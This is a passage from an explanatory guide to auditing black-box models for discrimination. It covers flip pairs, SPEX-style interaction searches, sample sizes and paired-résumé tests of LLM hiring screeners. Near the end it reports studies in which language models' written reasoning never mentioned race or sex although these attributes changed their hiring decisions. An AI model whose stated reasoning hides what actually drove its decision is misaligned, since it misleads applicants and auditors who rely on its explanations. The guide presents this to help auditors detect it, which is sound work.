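2. Find out which features the effect needs. Three people may have plenty in common by chance, such as being over 50. For each person, the auditor replaces one other feature with values from 20 background records and flips the sex again each time. The average drop in the 20-point difference is the full effect of sex and that feature. It will be large for employment and for the co-signer, and zero for age. This takes 360 queries per person.
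3. Confirm the pattern with new flip pairs, using 250 from self-employed people with a co-signer and 250 from people who meet only one of the conditions. If all of the first group respond and none of the second do, the auditor can say that at least 98.8% of pairs respond in the first group and at most 1.2% in the second, each with 95% confidence.

If three pairs respond in the first step, the whole process takes 8,080 queries, which leaves nearly 2,000 for another lead. If applicants who meet both conditions are too rare to supply 250 records, the auditor can set those two fields on other people's applications, but should report that the pairs are hybrids.

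The last step matters because plausible leads are often wrong or trivial. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a subgroup whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

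It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test on the model itself. Most of those described real effects too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A simple script that looked for the three kinds of flaw they had planted found all 24 planted flaws. An auditor who knows what to look for may therefore do as well with a direct search, and should test any other lead before reporting it.

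*CAFÉ* recommends a similar order for checking whether a model still relies on information it was supposed to forget. The auditor first measures the information's total influence, then uses further queries to find the channels through which it acts. If the audit tolerates a small total, a model can stay below the limit because opposite effects offset each other, so *CAFÉ* suggests also examining the channels of models that pass narrowly. The same precaution makes sense when a group outcome test finds only a small gap, because, as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out, differences between groups in the contributions of individual features can cancel and leave no gap.

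## Auditing a language model

Many employers now screen job applications with large language models, which take in and produce text. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). An auditor of such a model has the same question as the bank's auditor, but a résumé has no sex field to change, and the model may produce different outputs from the same input.

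### Dividing a résumé into features

To compute interaction scores, the auditor first divides the text into features, which can be words, sentences or whole fields such as "education". The auditor then makes a feature absent by deleting it or masking it (replacing it with a placeholder). *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's verdict from positive to negative. Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, and only an interaction score shows that they work as a pair.

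The value function must also return a number. For a yes-or-no question, the auditor can use the probability of "yes". For longer answers, Kang and colleagues use the log-probability the model assigns to its original answer given the masked text.

Masking a name does not test for dependence on sex, though. Suppose a model has a 60% probability of inviting either Anna Reed or Paul Reed to an interview, but the probability falls to 50% when the name is masked, perhaps because a résumé without a name looks incomplete. The name then scores 10 percentage points for both applicants, although the model treats them alike. To test for dependence on sex, the auditor has to replace "Anna" with "Paul", just as the bank's auditor took replacement values from background records. Masked résumés are also easy to recognize as test queries, so a dishonest developer could treat them differently.

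Sex and race usually appear in several places in a text at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied names, titles, pronouns, affiliations, languages, and descriptions such as "empathetic" or "decisive". In one experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) signaled race only through membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two predominantly White ones. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine language models on 620 résumés, reports that the models could recover applicants' backgrounds from the prose at an overall rate of 0.757, even without the obvious identifying fields.

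The interactions that appear depend on how the auditor divides these cues. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of an interview if anything in the résumé shows that the applicant is a woman, and 50% otherwise. One résumé has a woman's name and "she/her" in the header, and a women's rugby club further down.

| Features | Change from masking one feature (points) | Shapley value of each | Pure effects of combinations |
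|---|---|---|---|
| Name, pronoun and club | 0 | −3.3 | +10 for each pair, −10 for all three |
| Header and club | 0 | −5 | +10 |
| All three cues as one feature | +10 | −10 | None |

The model is the same in every row. An auditor who masked one word at a time would conclude that none of the three cues matters, because the remaining two would still reveal the applicant's sex. Treating all three cues as one feature avoids this error.

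Large features can also hide interactions. If the model marks down women who mention a career break, and the auditor treats the whole résumé as one feature, the explanation can't show the interaction between gender and the career break because both are inside that feature. The best division for an audit is probably one feature for all the identity cues and smaller features for everything else.

### Searching hundreds of words

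A 300-word résumé has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million groups of three. Kang and colleagues note that methods that score every combination up to a given size stop being practical at around 20 features. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000. It assumes that only a few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each involves only a few words.

SPEX works with Fourier coefficients instead of pure effects. If M is the set of masked words, the model's output is

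f(M) = Σ (−1)^|M∩T| F(T)

The sum runs over every set of words T, and |M∩T| is the number of masked words in T. The sum adds the coefficient F(T) when that number is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. Standard formulas convert the coefficients into pure effects, Shapley values or interaction scores. Kang and colleagues chose this form because it keeps small random variations in the outputs small, whereas calculating pure effects directly can amplify them.

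The search has four steps:

1. Query the model with masks chosen so that all possible sets of words fall into 256 bins. The outputs reveal the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the queries after switching certain words between masked and unmasked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
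3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which words are in the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far. This may leave other bins with only one large coefficient, so repeat the search until nothing new appears.

The method does this by sorting the sets into bins in three independent ways. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but is large even for short texts. In the table, accuracy is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The last column gives the best result from a method that scores features one at a time.

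| Task | Length | Queries per text | SPEX accuracy | Without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions across several documents | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

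Shapley values did far worse. Their accuracy was −6.77 for the shorter film reviews in the table. A score below zero is worse than always predicting the average. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values are designed to add up to the full output, not to predict the output for every mask.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that SPEX has results on only a few datasets. None of the datasets in the table involves hiring.

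*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed only about a tenth as many queries for the same accuracy on a film-review task and an image-captioning task. The researchers had noticed that large interactions usually come with large effects for their subsets. When they removed one feature from each of the sets with the largest coefficients, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks, trains the trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients. It keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough in the researchers' tests. They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for a text with n features, which would be about 4,900 to 19,700 queries for a 300-word résumé.

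ProxySHAP, the tree-based method from Thies and colleagues, can handle more than 1,000 features. But correcting its scores for groups of three words in a 300-word résumé would require sampling far more than 90,000 (300²) coalitions.

### What a missing interaction means

Some recent evidence suggests that interactions in language models are sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's outputs on masked inputs with little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes a theorem that predicts sparsity under three conditions, including that the model does not rely on interactions among very many features. It also reports a similar pattern in several models, including Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

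But a small interaction can still keep someone from getting a job. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 4 points when a résumé has both a woman's name and a career break. Random masks that hide half the features leave both in place a quarter of the time, so the penalty adds 4² × ¼ × ¾ = 3 to the variance of the outputs. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 20 points, their total variance is 400, and an explanation could leave out the penalty and still have an accuracy above 0.99. SPEX's accuracy on film reviews is 0.76, which leaves 32 times the penalty's share of the variance unexplained.

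Penalties that depend on more features are even easier to miss. A 40-point penalty that applies only when five phrases appear together is spread over 32 Fourier coefficients of 1.25 points each. A search that keeps only the 200 largest coefficients might drop all 32.

Tree-based methods can also miss interactions. Thies and colleagues show that the trees give a set of features an interaction score of exactly zero if those features never appear together on a path from the top of a tree to a leaf. The language model may still combine those features, because the score reflects how the trees split the data. Butler and colleagues also found that boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function made of five-feature interactions with no accompanying smaller ones.

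The auditor also can't put a guaranteed limit on what the search missed. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that methods which fit a simpler model to the outputs have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern AI systems. They prove a guarantee for their own method, but it covers only the effect of removing one part of the text at a time, and the method needs the model's gradients, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

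An auditor should therefore report that an interaction was "not among the 200 largest" rather than write "no interaction". If the audit plan names a combination, such as sex and career breaks, it is better to test it directly with four versions of each résumé: a woman's name and a man's name, each with and without a career break.

### Paired résumés

Most of the evidence about hiring models comes from flip pairs, used here to mean two résumés that differ only in cues to race or sex. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. Both résumés in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model saw one résumé at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap means the model favored White names.

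| Model | Release | Gap in "yes" answers (points) | 95% interval | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% |

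GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models that significantly favored White names. Every later model either favored Black names or showed no significant gap.

GPT-5.4-mini looks neutral on average, but its answer changed in 1,775 pairs, with 904 changes favoring the Black name and 871 the White name. If the model always gave the same answer to the same text, each change would prove that the name affected the answer. Gao and colleagues sought this consistency by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. But Keita and colleagues cite evidence that identical requests can still return different outputs, and they included a small test with repeated prompts as a baseline. Without such a baseline, it isn't clear how many of the 1,775 changes are noise. An auditor should also swap names within the same group, because a model may respond to a particular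 name for reasons unrelated to race.

Using many names also helps with this. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and keeps the surname the same for men and women within each racial group.

The prompt can affect an audit's result as much as the model does. Karvonen and Marks found almost no racial gap in interview rates when they used a simple hiring prompt that told models not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points, and all the gaps favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. An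 auditor who tests a model with a made-up prompt could therefore clear a system that discriminates under the employer's real one.

The choice of output can also affect what an audit finds. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and prompted five older models to estimate a salary, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates in the regular recruiter role averaged $899 more for men, but in the study by Gao and colleagues, the same model's answer was "yes" 1.85 percentage points more often for women than for men.

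The two studies also changed different things. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, so the researchers tested the two separately in a further test on 300 résumés and four models. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronoun raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap counts as dependence on sex only if the audit plan treats the descriptions as part of that attribute.

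The model also has to recognize the cue. In a check on 504 of the résumés, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. When they didn't identify the background correctly, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A null result for Native American applicants would therefore be weak evidence that the model is unaffected by that background when it does recognize it.

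*Beyond the Name* found that when a model had to choose between two résumés, it selected one group at 0.39 times the rate of the other across 41,717 comparisons. The gap came from the format and the order of the résumés, not from bias. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the effect of order.

### Random answers and sample size

If a model says "yes" half the time at random, two identical résumés will get different answers half the time, so the auditor has to compare rates. For a test at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent answers needed for each version is

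n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of "yes". For rates of 49% and 51%, n is about 9,800, or 19,600 queries in total. A 10-point difference near 50% takes only about 390 answers per version.

The answers should come from many different résumés, because asking about one résumé 9,800 times would give a precise result for that applicant but little information about anyone else.

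Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness and makes pairing more useful. If 7.4% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-5.4-mini, detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,450 pairs. But at zero temperature the model gives its most likely answer, so an auditor wouldn't see a drop in the probability of "yes" from 70% to 60%. If the employer runs the model at a higher temperature, one applicant in ten would lose an interview because of that drop.

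Output probabilities solve both problems when the interface provides them. The auditor reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and divides the first by their sum. One query then gives the 70% directly, whereas a sampled "yes" or "no" gives only a noisy hint of it. Differences between résumés are the main remaining source of variation. If the change in probability has a standard deviation of 10 points across pairs, the auditor needs

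n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/2)² = 196

pairs to detect an average change of two points. That is 392 queries instead of 19,600.

Kang and colleagues used output probabilities to study GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and it answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX requires a number for each masked text, so they used the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False". SPEX found a negative interaction among both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model may have been responding to the original trolley problem.

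Probabilities help less if the model writes out its reasoning first. The probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the auditor has to generate several answers for each résumé and average the probabilities.

### Influences missing from the written reasoning

An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for mentions of race or sex can miss bias in its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings where the models' decisions showed a significant gap. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned either attribute.

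They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had specific training in reasoning, in a setting where it chose Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either attribute. If those 63 are a random sample of such cases, the reasoning mentions race or sex in at most 4.6% of them, with 95% confidence. Some of the decisions may have changed by chance, leaving no influence to mention, but random changes would not explain the overall gap.

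The 2026 evidence from Keita and colleagues is less direct. They requested a short written recommendation separately from the salary estimate, and measured its tone instead of looking for mentions of sex. Recommendations for women had more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency, mostly because the models echoed the descriptions in the résumés. Changing only the name, title and pronoun rarely changed these measures significantly, though it changed the salary estimate in half of the cases tested.

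Reasoning that never mentions sex is therefore poor evidence that sex had no effect. An auditor can still use it to decide what to test. If the stated reason for rejecting a woman is a lack of leadership experience, but the model accepts the same résumé with a man's name, the auditor can add the same leadership role to both versions and check whether the decisions still differ.
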